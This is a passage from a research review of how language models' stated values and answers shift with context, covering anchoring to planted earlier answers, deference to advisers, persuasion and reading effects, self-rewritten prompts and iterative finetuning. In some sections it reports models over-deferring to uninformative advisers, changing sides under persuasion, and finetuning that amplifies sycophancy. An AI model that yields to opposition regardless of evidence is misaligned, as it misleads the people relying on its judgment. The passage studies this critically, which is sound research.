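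Of these experiments, only the even-number task tests whether a different first answer would have lasted equally well. It would not have, since the model kept about 91% of its own answers and about 26% of the planted ones. But the planted answers should have been easy to reject, because the model does this task perfectly on its own, and it still kept about a quarter of them. On a value question that the model finds difficult, nothing comparable would show that the planted answer was a mistake, so the model might keep it much more often.

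All the experiments used questions with correct answers, including latitudes, trivia and school mathematics. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias as Gemma, but these models are now old, so the results can't be read as estimates for current systems. A version for value questions would be easy to build. It could keep the shown, hidden, replaced and relabelled answers, but would have to drop the adviser's stated accuracy, which has no meaning when no answer is correct.

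### When the model meets disagreement

The adviser's accuracy did allow a comparison with ideal reasoning. If a model gives its first answer a probability p of being correct, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and it should keep its answer.

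When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have if the advice was opposed, and only about 1.1 times as much if the advice agreed. In the example, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would leave the model 37% confident, and it would switch. Opposing advice also had about twice the proper weight when the first answer was visible, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing that answer.

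The clearest case is an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice on a two-option question is no better than a guess. When Gemma couldn't see its own initial answer, it still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They add that sycophancy alone would not explain the pattern, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma hardly overweighted agreement.

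A shared context can therefore distort a retest in either direction. Repeating the question neutrally inflates agreement, because seeing its earlier answer makes the model more likely to repeat it. Repeating the question in a way that reads as an objection ("Are you sure honesty matters more?") may reduce agreement. A model that gives way does not necessarily have a weak preference, since Gemma also gave way to an adviser who knew nothing.

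### From one question to the next

Questionnaires rarely repeat a question but ask many different ones in a row, so it matters whether the answer to one changes the answer to the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

The questions covered 120 subjects, each a thing or a group of people, with six yes/no questions per subject. Some were about categories, such as whether chess is a sport. Others were much closer to value questions, such as whether most lawyers are honest or most bankers care about the public good. Pairing each question with each of the other five, in both orders, gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

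For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and then measured its answer to the second in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The coupling between two questions q₁ and q₂ is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

where ℓ is the log-odds and a₁ the inserted answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of calling lawyers trustworthy after a planted "yes" to their being honest, and a 40% chance after a planted "no". The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.41, so the coupling is 0.81. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so nothing else can have caused the difference.

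Changing the planted answer moved the probability of "yes" on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Like wording and layout, earlier answers mostly affect questions on which a model is undecided. In about two thirds of the test pairs, post-trained models gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked it alone.

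Coupling can be reasonable. Someone who has said that most lawyers are honest has a good reason to call most of them trustworthy (positive coupling), and someone who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable (negative coupling). A model that reasons well from its earlier answers will show both kinds. This is a problem for measurement because the researcher chose the earlier answer. Planting the opposite answer would have led to a different second answer, and a questionnaire score would record either one as the model's view.

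Armstrong also looked for the mechanism inside the models. At each token, a model has an internal state, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. For each question, subtracting the state at a planted "No" from the state at a planted "Yes" gives a direction in the space of possible states. Questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. On subjects held back for testing, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

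Averaging these directions over many questions gives a single shared direction, u. Armstrong then removed it by replacing each state h with

h − (h·u − m)u

which sets the part of the state that lies along u to m, its average value in ordinary text. In every model, this left at most 17% of the coupling. Removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% in the models with post-training. So a model's "yes" to a question about chess and its "yes" to a question about lawyers leave much the same trace, and later answers depend on that trace.

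It is less clear that the trace records a commitment. Removing it also changed answers to questions asked alone, where there was no earlier answer. Even with a gentler version of the procedure, which leaves the prompt's first token untouched, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as it did without the procedure to only 60% of these questions. Armstrong infers that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. The experiment also did not relabel the earlier answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, so a "yes" from the user might have left a similar trace.

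The most surprising result is that a planted "yes" usually made the next "yes" less likely in 15 of the 19 post-trained models, where fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 19% of pairs were positive. In the three base models, which had no post-training, most pairs were positive. Armstrong compared each base model with its post-trained version and found that, after post-training, a push along the shared direction had the opposite of its intended effect on more questions. In Mistral-7B, the share of such questions rose from zero to 49%.

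The system prompt can also reverse the pull. The main experiment told models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of pairs were positive under this prompt, compared with 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The other five models that Armstrong tested in both roles changed much less. One possible reason for the reversals is that a simulated survey respondent is expected to have mixed opinions, while an assistant is expected to be consistent, but Armstrong didn't test this.

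This makes it hard to correct for the effect of earlier answers after the fact. A conversation full of endorsements may push the next answer towards endorsement or away from it, depending on the model and its instructions. Armstrong's results concern single-word answers that the models did not choose themselves, and an answer that a model has written and explained could have a different effect.

### A model's own answer among written alternatives

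*STONIC*, the study that comes closest to value questions, found that models prefer their own answers. It tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations from four collections, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over how to deploy AI. Each model rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own short answer saying what should be done and why.

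A scoring program then estimated which of ten values, such as security and benevolence, each set of answers favoured. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation of these values was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text.

The scoring program detected no value in almost half of the free answers. This kind of error lowers a correlation even if a model's priorities stay the same, so it may explain some of the apparent change in priorities when the model writes freely. *STONIC* treats these figures as exploratory because no configuration met the study's own standard for coverage on all four collections. The rank correlation also uses only ten values, so for any one model it would have to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from chance.

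The comparison with the model's own answer came later. Each model saw its free answer next to each ready-made alternative, again in both orders. It scored +1 if it picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the alternative both times, and 0 if it switched with the order. All 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria had a positive average, ranging from 0.508 to 0.932, with a median of 0.790. A model would score 0.79 if, for example, it stuck to its own answer in 85% of comparisons, to the alternative in 6%, and switched in the other 9%. (The two groups of 17 configurations overlap but aren't the same.)

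Anchoring to an earlier answer is unlikely to explain this result, unless the models recognised their own writing. The prompt never told the model which answer was its own. It asked only which was "closer to what you would do or endorse", the same prompt the study used for two ready-made responses. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the pull towards an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to someone else.

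A simpler explanation is that the same disposition produced both answers. The model first described what should be done, and when asked later which of two courses of action was closer to what it would do, it picked the one it had described. A model with settled views should do this almost every time, so under this explanation the puzzling result is that some models scored only about 0.5.

The alternatives may also have been weak. In three of the four collections, the ready-made responses were the two sides of a dilemma, which a free answer can avoid. If a friend asks about a mediocre project and the alternatives are to be blunt or to offer false praise, a model can write that it would praise the effort and suggest two improvements. Most people would prefer that answer no matter who had written it. The free answer also had to include a reason, while some of the ready-made ones only stated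 an action.

A model may also prefer its own answers for their style, since it produces the phrasing it assigns the highest probability and may favour the same phrasing when it judges. *STONIC* reports that models often preferred their own answer even when the values inferred from it differed from those in their other responses. That fits a preference for style or quality better than a preference for particular values, though the scorer is so noisy that the apparent differences in values could be errors.

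Comparisons with answers written by other models would separate these explanations. If a model prefers another model's free answer to the ready-made alternatives by almost the same margin as it prefers its own, the alternatives were weak. If it prefers its own answer to another model's answer that recommends the same action, style is the likely reason. If it still prefers its own recommendation after a third model has rewritten both answers in the same style, it prefers the content. *STONIC* compared own answers only with the ready-made ones, so its 0.790 probably reflects a mixture of these causes. The simplest guess is that shared content and weak alternatives account for most of it. The figure isn't an estimate of the own-answer effect, because measuring that requires telling the model that the answer is its own.

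### Does a longer history make answers steadier?

Two studies of personality questionnaires seem to disagree about the effect of conversation history. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that it generally makes answers more consistent, while *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) found that it makes most models less consistent. Neither study asked about values, but their methods apply directly to value questionnaires.

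Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire in two ways, with each item in a fresh context and with all the earlier items and answers visible. They ran it three times for each of five kinds of variation and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. When the order of the response options changed between runs, GPT-4-Turbo gave matching scores on 45% of items in fresh contexts and 91% in a shared context. Across the 35 combinations of model and variation, showing earlier items and answers raised the share of matching items in 26 and lowered it in 8.

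Answers were more consistent when the models could see their earlier answers, but the personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo also moved far from the ones they had in fresh contexts. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the consistency to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, in this case its own earlier answers.

They then ran a version of the test for an anchored habit. The models had chosen option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. The researchers rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have chosen C every time. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B then switched to C completely. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for roughly 30 to 35 items and continued to vary their answers on the rest.

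So for the first two models, planted answers quite different from the real ones persisted at least as well, which is what defines an anchored habit. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models also drew on a personality of their own. But the manipulation was extreme, because any text predictor would tend to continue a long unbroken run of the same letter. And because the planted answer was always C, we can't tell from the experiment whether the models were copying a neutral opinion or just a letter.

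Tosato and colleagues gave models two questionnaires with 71 items in total at temperature zero, reworded the items between runs, and measured how much each item's score varied. Including the conversation history greatly increased this variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but reduced it in the four larger models.

| | Sandhan and colleagues | Tosato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
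| Models tested with and without history | 7 | 23 |
| What changed between runs | Temperature, option wording, option order, instructions or item wording | Item wording |
| Measure of consistency | Share of items with the same score in all three runs | Spread of each item's scores across runs |
| Effect of history | More consistent in 26 of 35 comparisons | Less consistent in smaller models, more in larger ones |

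The same tendency to copy can produce both results. Suppose a model answers ten statements in a shared context and gives each one the answer it gave to the first. In fresh contexts, it would endorse the first statement in half of its paraphrases and each of the other nine in 95%. If the first answer happens to be the same in every run, all ten answers match across runs, and seeing earlier answers appears to have made the model perfectly consistent. If the model instead endorses the first statement in only half of its paraphrases, the other nine answers change with it. With endorsement scored as 1 and rejection as 0, the standard deviation of each of those nine scores rises from 0.22 in fresh contexts to 0.50. If one of those nine statements had come first, copying would have made the answer to the undecided statement more stable.

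The apparent stabilising effect of history therefore depends partly on how similar the histories are. Sandhan and colleagues kept the items in the same order in all three runs, so each answer followed the same questions and often the same answers. When the wording of every item changes, an early difference between two runs can affect the later answers.

The studies disagree less when the comparison is closer. Sandhan and colleagues also tested paraphrased items. With history, the share of these items with matching scores fell from 55% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they name by size, but rose from 47% to 73% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 54% to 63% for Llama-3.1-405B. Tosato and colleagues likewise found that history made larger models more consistent but not small ones. The match is imperfect, because GPT-3.5-Turbo also became less consistent.

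Two details limit what the second study can show about model size. It reports a p-value below 0.001 for the four larger models, but a signed-rank test on four models can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. The test must have pooled the individual items, so it shows that history steadied these four models but doesn't show much about large models in general. The prompts also differed, because every item without history came with the full rating scale, labeled from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), while with history only the first item did and later prompts just asked for a number from 1 to 5. Some of the extra variation in small models may therefore come from not having the scale labels repeated, rather than from seeing their own answers.

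Question order can matter only when the model can see earlier questions. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the items 250 times with the conversation history present. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3, so this is modest variation for a typical item. Sandhan and colleagues compared random order with grouping the items by trait and with rotating through the traits. The two GPT models kept similar profiles in all three. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed, and grouping by trait changed them most. These two models had also copied the planted answers, which suggests that a run of similar items lets an early answer carry over to the rest.

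In an experiment by Sandhan and colleagues, seeing its earlier answers made GPT-3.5-Turbo agree with itself far more often but hardly improved its portrayal of fictional characters. The researchers use the experiment to argue that the shared context gives the truer picture, because people use models in conversations. The model played 32 characters, such as those from *Harry Potter*, whose personalities human annotators had rated, and filled in a questionnaire three times as each one. Seeing its earlier answers raised the share of items with matching scores from 35% to 51%. It raised the score on the study's index of similarity to the human ratings from 67.9 to 68.7, where picking answers at random scored 67.4.

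## How stated values change when answers are fed back many times

The experiments so far mostly showed a model an earlier answer once and measured its effect on the next. In a long conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for every later answer, and some software passes a model's output back to it for dozens of rounds. If a model's own earlier answer has an effect that looks small over one step, that effect may fade over many steps, or it may preserve a first answer that the model reached by chance.

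### Two models and a chain of answers

A Markov chain is a sequence in which the probabilities at each step depend only on the outcome of the step before. Suppose two models answer the honesty question repeatedly. Model 1 is shown its last answer and repeats it with probability 0.95, whichever answer it was. Model 2 is not shown any earlier answers and answers "honesty" with probability 0.95 each time.

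Successive answers from Model 1 match 95% of the time. Those from Model 2 are independent, so they match only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Model 1 therefore has the higher agreement even though it has no preference. If its probability of answering "honesty" at one step is p, its probability at the next is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), which equals p only when p is 0.5.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
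| Successive answers that match | 95% | 90.5% |
| "Honesty" in the long run | 50% | 95% |
| "Honesty" ten steps after a first answer of "honesty" | 67% | 95% |
| "Honesty" ten steps after a first answer of "kindness" | 33% | 95% |

The 67% is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰. By fifty steps it has fallen to 50.3%, but few researchers ask a question fifty times.

The same arithmetic works for any model that sees only its last answer. Let a be the probability of "honesty" after a visible "honesty", and b the probability of "honesty" after a visible "kindness". The long-run share of "honesty" is b / (1 − a + b). After n steps, the gap in the probability of "honesty" between a chain that starts with "honesty" and one that starts with "kindness" is (a − b)ⁿ. We can measure a − b in a single step by planting each answer. In an earlier example, a was 95% and b was 65%, so a − b is 0.30, the long-run share is 93%,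 and the gap falls below 3 percentage points after three steps.

The long-run share of an answer can differ from its share in fresh contexts. Suppose a model choosing between honesty and kindness picks honesty 70% of the time in fresh contexts, and seeing its previous answer multiplies the odds of repeating it by eight. The model then picks honesty about 95% of the time after "honesty" and 23% of the time after "kindness", which gives a long-run share of 82% for honesty. That share has risen by 12 percentage points only because the model's own answers were fed back to it.

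In a real conversation, all the earlier answers stay in view, so the first one can have a permanent effect. For example, a model with no preference between two values might start with one notional vote for each, then pick each value with probability proportional to its votes and answers so far (a process known as Pólya's urn). If the first answer is "honesty", the next is "honesty" with probability 2/3. The share of "honesty" eventually settles, but the level depends on the early answers. When the first answer is "honesty", the model ends up favouring it in 75% of conversations, however long they run.

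### When a chain returns to the model's prior

Psychologists have studied chains like these as iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language or a rule from examples that the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish worked out in 2007 where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible hypotheses before it sees any examples. It sees data d, draws a hypothesis h′ from its updated probabilities, and uses h′ to produce data for the next learner. The probability of moving from hypothesis h to h′ is

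P(h′ | h) = Σ P(h′ | d) P(d | h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. If h already follows the prior, the data it produces follow P(d), and summing P(h′ | d) P(d) gives P(h′), which is the prior again. A chain that can reach every hypothesis therefore settles on the prior and loses all trace of its starting point.

For a value question, the hypotheses might be two kinds of adviser that a conversation could call for. The honest adviser answers "honesty" 90% of the time and the other does so 10% of the time; otherwise, both answer "kindness". The model's prior for the honest adviser is 0.70, which rises to 0.95 after one "honesty" or falls to 0.21 after one "kindness". If the model samples an adviser from these probabilities, answers as that adviser would, and passes only the answer on, the chain eventually samples the honest adviser 70% of the time. After ten steps, less than 1% of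 the initial difference between a chain started with "honesty" and one started with "kindness" remains.

This result depends on how the model samples. Always choosing the most probable hypothesis, as the model might at temperature zero, can erase a preference or exaggerate it. In this example, the model would follow the last answer, and the chain would settle at 50%. With a prior of 0.95, it would pick the honest adviser whatever the last answer was, and the chain would stay at 100%.

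Faithful copying also slows the return to the prior. If the two advisers gave their favoured answer 99% of the time instead of 90%, 62% of the initial difference would remain after ten steps. If each answer identified the adviser perfectly, the chain would never leave its starting point, so its long-run behaviour would provide no information about the model's prior.

Zhu and Griffiths used the method on GPT-4 in 2024, feeding each output into the next prompt. In tasks such as judging causes and estimating everyday quantities, the priors they recovered were broadly similar to people's. These tasks don't involve values, but a researcher could use the same design to study values by starting some chains from "honesty" and others from "kindness" and checking whether they converge. Most studies of feedback start every chain from the same point, so they can show whether answers change but not whether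 the final answers depend on the starting point.

### Arguments and reading from others

A conversation also contains text written by other people and models. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models answer a question, carry out a task that added text to their context, and answer the question again. The tasks included debate, persuasion, reading and research. In the debates, two models took opposite sides on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were requests that a model might accept or refuse. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. The reading and research tasks used 51 items from political surveys, and in the reading task the models read up to 80,000 words of political and historical writing.

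| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research on the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

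The figures are the share of answers that changed sides. More changed after debate than after reading, but that may be because the two tasks used different questions. Geng and colleagues chose debate topics on which models from different companies often disagree, and a model is more likely to be undecided on those.

Web research probably had little effect because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries in its context. When models read conservative works, their answers generally shifted more as they read more, up to about 80,000 tokens, while progressive works usually caused a shift early or not at all. The models mostly began with progressive answers, which left them more room to move in the conservative direction.

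To find out which sentences caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. After reading conservative works with nothing blanked out, Grok 4 had changed sides on 90% of the items selected for this test. With the sentences missing, it still changed sides on 83% to 90% of them. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its statements on the topic. However, a long political book leaves little doubt about its author's views even without 200 of its sentences, so a model could infer the missing opinion from the rest.

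These shifts exist only while the text is in the context, so a new context would restore the original answers unless the software carries over a summary. Geng and colleagues retested each model immediately after the task and did not measure how long a shift lasts as the conversation moves on to other topics.

### A model that rewrites its own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tested how six models revised their own system prompts, starting from an empty prompt. In each round, the model read the current version, drafted a new one, tried the draft in test conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. The models were told to do as they liked, to make themselves happier, or to make themselves better. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs, most with a limit of 20 rounds.

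Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, starting with the first adopted prompt, but the wording around them kept changing. When GPT-4o was trying to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were new, though the length stayed between 200 and 300 words. Between rounds 49 and 50 of its longest run, it kept the same eight sections and swapped adjectives, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded".

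Stroganov also searched the prompts for 14 families of value words and compared the final versions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of families two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a prompt with honesty, curiosity and clarity shares two of five families with one that has honesty, curiosity, care and growth, for an index of 0.40. The average was 0.587 for two runs of the same model and 0.476 for runs of different models. With the model names shuffled, "same model" pairs averaged 0.493, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance, though modest. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, at 0.77, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least, at 0.28.

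The stable core also did not always persist. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared at some point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost some of them by shortening its prompts, one of which went from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini 3 Pro replaced its whole vocabulary at most steps. In one happiness run, it adopted personas including a Weaver, a Gardener and a Prism, and returned to each of them every few rounds. A chain that cycles like this never settles, although a researcher who sampled it at the right moments would find the same persona each time.

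Whether a model declared itself finished depended mostly on which model it was. Both Claude models did so in every run, Grok 4 in 67% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 44%, Gemini 3 Pro in 22% and GPT-4o in 11%. A model can decide to stop without having reached an equilibrium, though Stroganov calls stopping convergence. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds, so its runs hardly test whether its stated values would survive many rounds of feedback. The best test is the one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, which kept the shared value vocabulary to the end.

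This result is compatible with a chain that settles on the model's prior. Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, with no system prompt, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, at 0.03 to 0.17 on the Jaccard index, partly because most models mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families. All the runs started from an empty prompt, so they can't show whether a model that started with a prompt about loyalty and obedience would also have ended up with honesty and curiosity.

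A value word that stays in the prompt may also have little effect on behaviour. Stroganov had each model compare answers produced under an old prompt with answers produced under its replacement, showing them in both orders. GPT-4o's verdict flipped with the order in all 20 comparisons, which Stroganov takes as a sign that the rewriting changed nothing. But the verdicts would also flip if GPT-4o tended to choose answers by their position.

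### Repeating one answer

Repeating an answer such as "honesty" in a conversation can push a model only so far. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this limit in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They put a question in a prompt, followed it with the same asserted answer repeated N times, and examined what happened as N grew.

The limit comes from attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention produces a weighted average. In a simplified version, the question contributes a value v₀ with weight w₀, and each copy of the assertion contributes v with weight w, which gives

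(w₀v₀ + Nwv) / (w₀ + Nw)

The first few copies change this average a lot, but the thousandth barely changes it. Hu and colleagues prove that the model's final internal state also converges, so the probabilities of the possible answers converge too. The proof covers a common way of encoding word positions and assumes an unlimited context window.

In the long run, an answer therefore ends up on the side where its limit lies, flipping if that is not the side it started on. In experiments on six small open models, with up to 1,000 repetitions, some answers changed at once, some after many repetitions and some never. An estimate from the models' internal states correctly predicted, in about 80% to 86% of cases on average, whether an answer would change.

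Taken literally, the proof implies something stranger than the paper discusses. As the number of repetitions N grows without bound, the weight on the question shrinks to zero, so the limit can depend on the question only through the asserted answer and the closing words of the prompt. The question still matters at 1,000 repetitions, and the levelling-off in the experiments is a more useful finding than the limit.

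If ten independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all gave the same answer to a two-option question, their agreement would multiply the odds that the answer was right by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000. Ten copies of one adviser's answer contain no more information than one copy, so a model whose response levels off as copies are added is closer to good reasoning than one that treats every copy as new evidence. Hu and colleagues used mostly factual questions, and their prompts did not present the repeated answer as the model's own, so the response to a run of the model's own answers to a value question might level off at a different point.

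### Training on a model's own output

A model's answers can also be fed back through training, which changes its weights and so affects its answers in fresh contexts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is trained on text that its predecessor wrote. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, as with rounding to the nearest whole number.

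The researchers first gave small and mid-sized open models a trait, such as misanthropy, sycophancy or a superstitious belief in luck, by training them on a few examples. Each trained model then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

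Amplification was rare when each cycle restarted from the original model and only the text carried over. When the models learned from documents instead of chat replies, it occurred in 12 of 270 trials. It was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. Belief in luck grew stronger over the cycles at some settings with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

The main pattern looks like iterated learning. Every cycle starts from the same original model, which serves as the prior, and the generated text is the data. When the model learned from few examples per cycle, traits often faded towards the original model's level. With 250 or 1,000 examples, a mystical, effusive manner that Roe and colleagues call "bliss" stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples it persisted for at least 20 cycles. In iterated learning theory, too, passing on more data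 slows the return to the prior. Persistence through 20 cycles is therefore poor evidence that the original model leaned towards a trait, since the researchers had introduced this one themselves.

The results differed with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the traits reliably grew stronger, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly did not grow stronger. Continuing from the latest weights breaks the assumption of a fixed prior, and DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the new model's replies from the original model's.

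Strong amplification usually damaged the writing. One model trained to believe in luck ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis. With DPO, replies became short and repetitive but stayed more readable, so a provider that kept training a model on preferences for its own recent replies might take longer to notice the change.

### Drift and equilibrium

Most of this evidence, except that on continual preference training, suggests that change levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that this is normal in a long conversation. At each turn, they measured how far three open models' word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's, using a standard distance between probability distributions. In one task, the models had to keep to a set of writing rules while a user asked for the opposite. In the other, they played a customer with a fixed goal. The distance fluctuated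 around a steady level.

To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

D(next) − D(now) = c + s × D(now) + noise

A negative slope s means that large distances tend to shrink, which they interpret as a restoring force, and the equilibrium is −c/s. The two models in the Markov chain example show that a negative slope is weak evidence of such a force. If "honesty" counts as 1 and "kindness" as 0, the line for Model 1 has a slope of −0.1 and an equilibrium of 0.5, and the line for Model 2 has a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 0.95. Model 2 has the steeper slope, but nothing pulls it back. Its answers are independent draws, so an unusual answer is likely to be followed by a usual one simply because usual answers are more common. In conversations of about ten turns, even a quantity that wanders with no equilibrium will often give a negative slope.

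The reminders are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Restating the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, and the other models also improved on at least some measures. So the equilibrium depends on what the conversation contains. But the distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure values. A model could shift from favoring honesty to favoring kindness without moving further from GPT-4.1, if GPT-4.1 made the same shift.

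Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured a value directly over conversations of 100 questions. They told two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B, to act as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of those close to them. This instruction appeared only in the first turn. A scoring system rated each answer from −10 to 10 by ranking it against reference texts. The researchers repeated every condition 50 times with the questions shuffled, so a run of unusual questions could not explain a trend.

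Scores under both instructions moved towards neutral as the conversation went on, slightly faster under the negative instruction. By then the context contained dozens of answers that followed the instruction, and a model strongly anchored to its earlier answers would have kept giving similar ones. These models' tendency to copy their earlier answers was evidently too weak to preserve the assigned value.

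It isn't clear what the models were returning to. If it was their own default, the negative instruction should fade faster when that default is favourable, because the answers start further from it. A conversation of the same length with no instruction would have shown whether the scores were approaching the default. Kim and colleagues tested only this one value in the long conversations, and a value that a model resists less might last longer.

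Stated values can also hold steady at the wrong level. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people the backgrounds and values of respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion study. Each simulated person had about six conversations on average, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and carried a summary of each conversation into the next. Another model then rated each person on two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

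| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

In their first conversations, most of the simulated people expressed values that differed from the ones they were assigned. At least 93% of all the simulated people then kept their initial values, so a researcher who used the first conversations as the baseline would miss the mismatch. The share with a traditional, survival-oriented profile rose from 10.3% in the assigned values to 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma by the end.

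The drift figures are probably too low. Atif and colleagues compared each person's first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two. With six conversations, the baseline makes up a third of the history, so only a large change in the later ones would show up. Even so, the drift would have to be far larger than reported to alter the main finding. A smaller test with 82 simulated people suggests that other personal details in the prompt are one cause of the initial error. When the prompt gave only the values and left out details such as age, country and religion, the share of simulated people who expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma.

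### Drift, random variation and revision

Drift is a systematic change in a model's stated values as context accumulates or as its answers are fed back to it. Other changes in its answers are sampling noise or sensible responses to a new argument or fact.

Random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, whatever the model prefers. If a model picks "honesty" over "kindness" with probability p in each of two independent draws, the chance of switching from "honesty" to "kindness" is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of switching back. Suppose 20 of 100 answers change after a model reads a book. Noise is enough to explain the changes if 10 move towards the author's views and 10 move away, but not if 18 move towards them and 2 move away. By this test, the reading results from Geng and colleagues include real drift, since stated views moved consistently towards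 the politics of the text.

The test fails if the researcher groups answers by where they started. Geng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 and counted movement away from the model's initial side as positive. A model that answers 40 or 60 at random would average 50 on a retest after either answer, so this measure would show a shift of 10 points even though nothing had changed. GPT-5's average shift of 29 points after debate is probably too large for this effect to explain fully, but the effect could explain a substantial part of smaller shifts, such as GPT-OSS-120B's 9 to 13 points.

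The comparison lacked a plain retest, in which the model answers twice with no task in between, so it does not establish how much of the change is noise. GPT-5's change of only 1.7% after web research suggests that its answers to the political questions hardly varied by chance. No such figure exists for the moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS-120B changed 23% to 24% of its answers after debate and after every persuasion technique, as would happen if about a quarter of its answers changed on any retest.

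Separating drift from revision is harder, because both are systematic. One clue is whether good reasons change answers more than poor ones do. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2% of its answers when the persuading model used relevant facts and 15.1% when it cited the views of high-status people. For GPT-5 the figures were 72.7% and 64.4%, and its answers on the 0 to 100 scale moved slightly further in response to high-status views than to facts. GPT-5's changes therefore look less like a response to the quality of the reasons than Claude's do, although other people's considered views can also be a reason.

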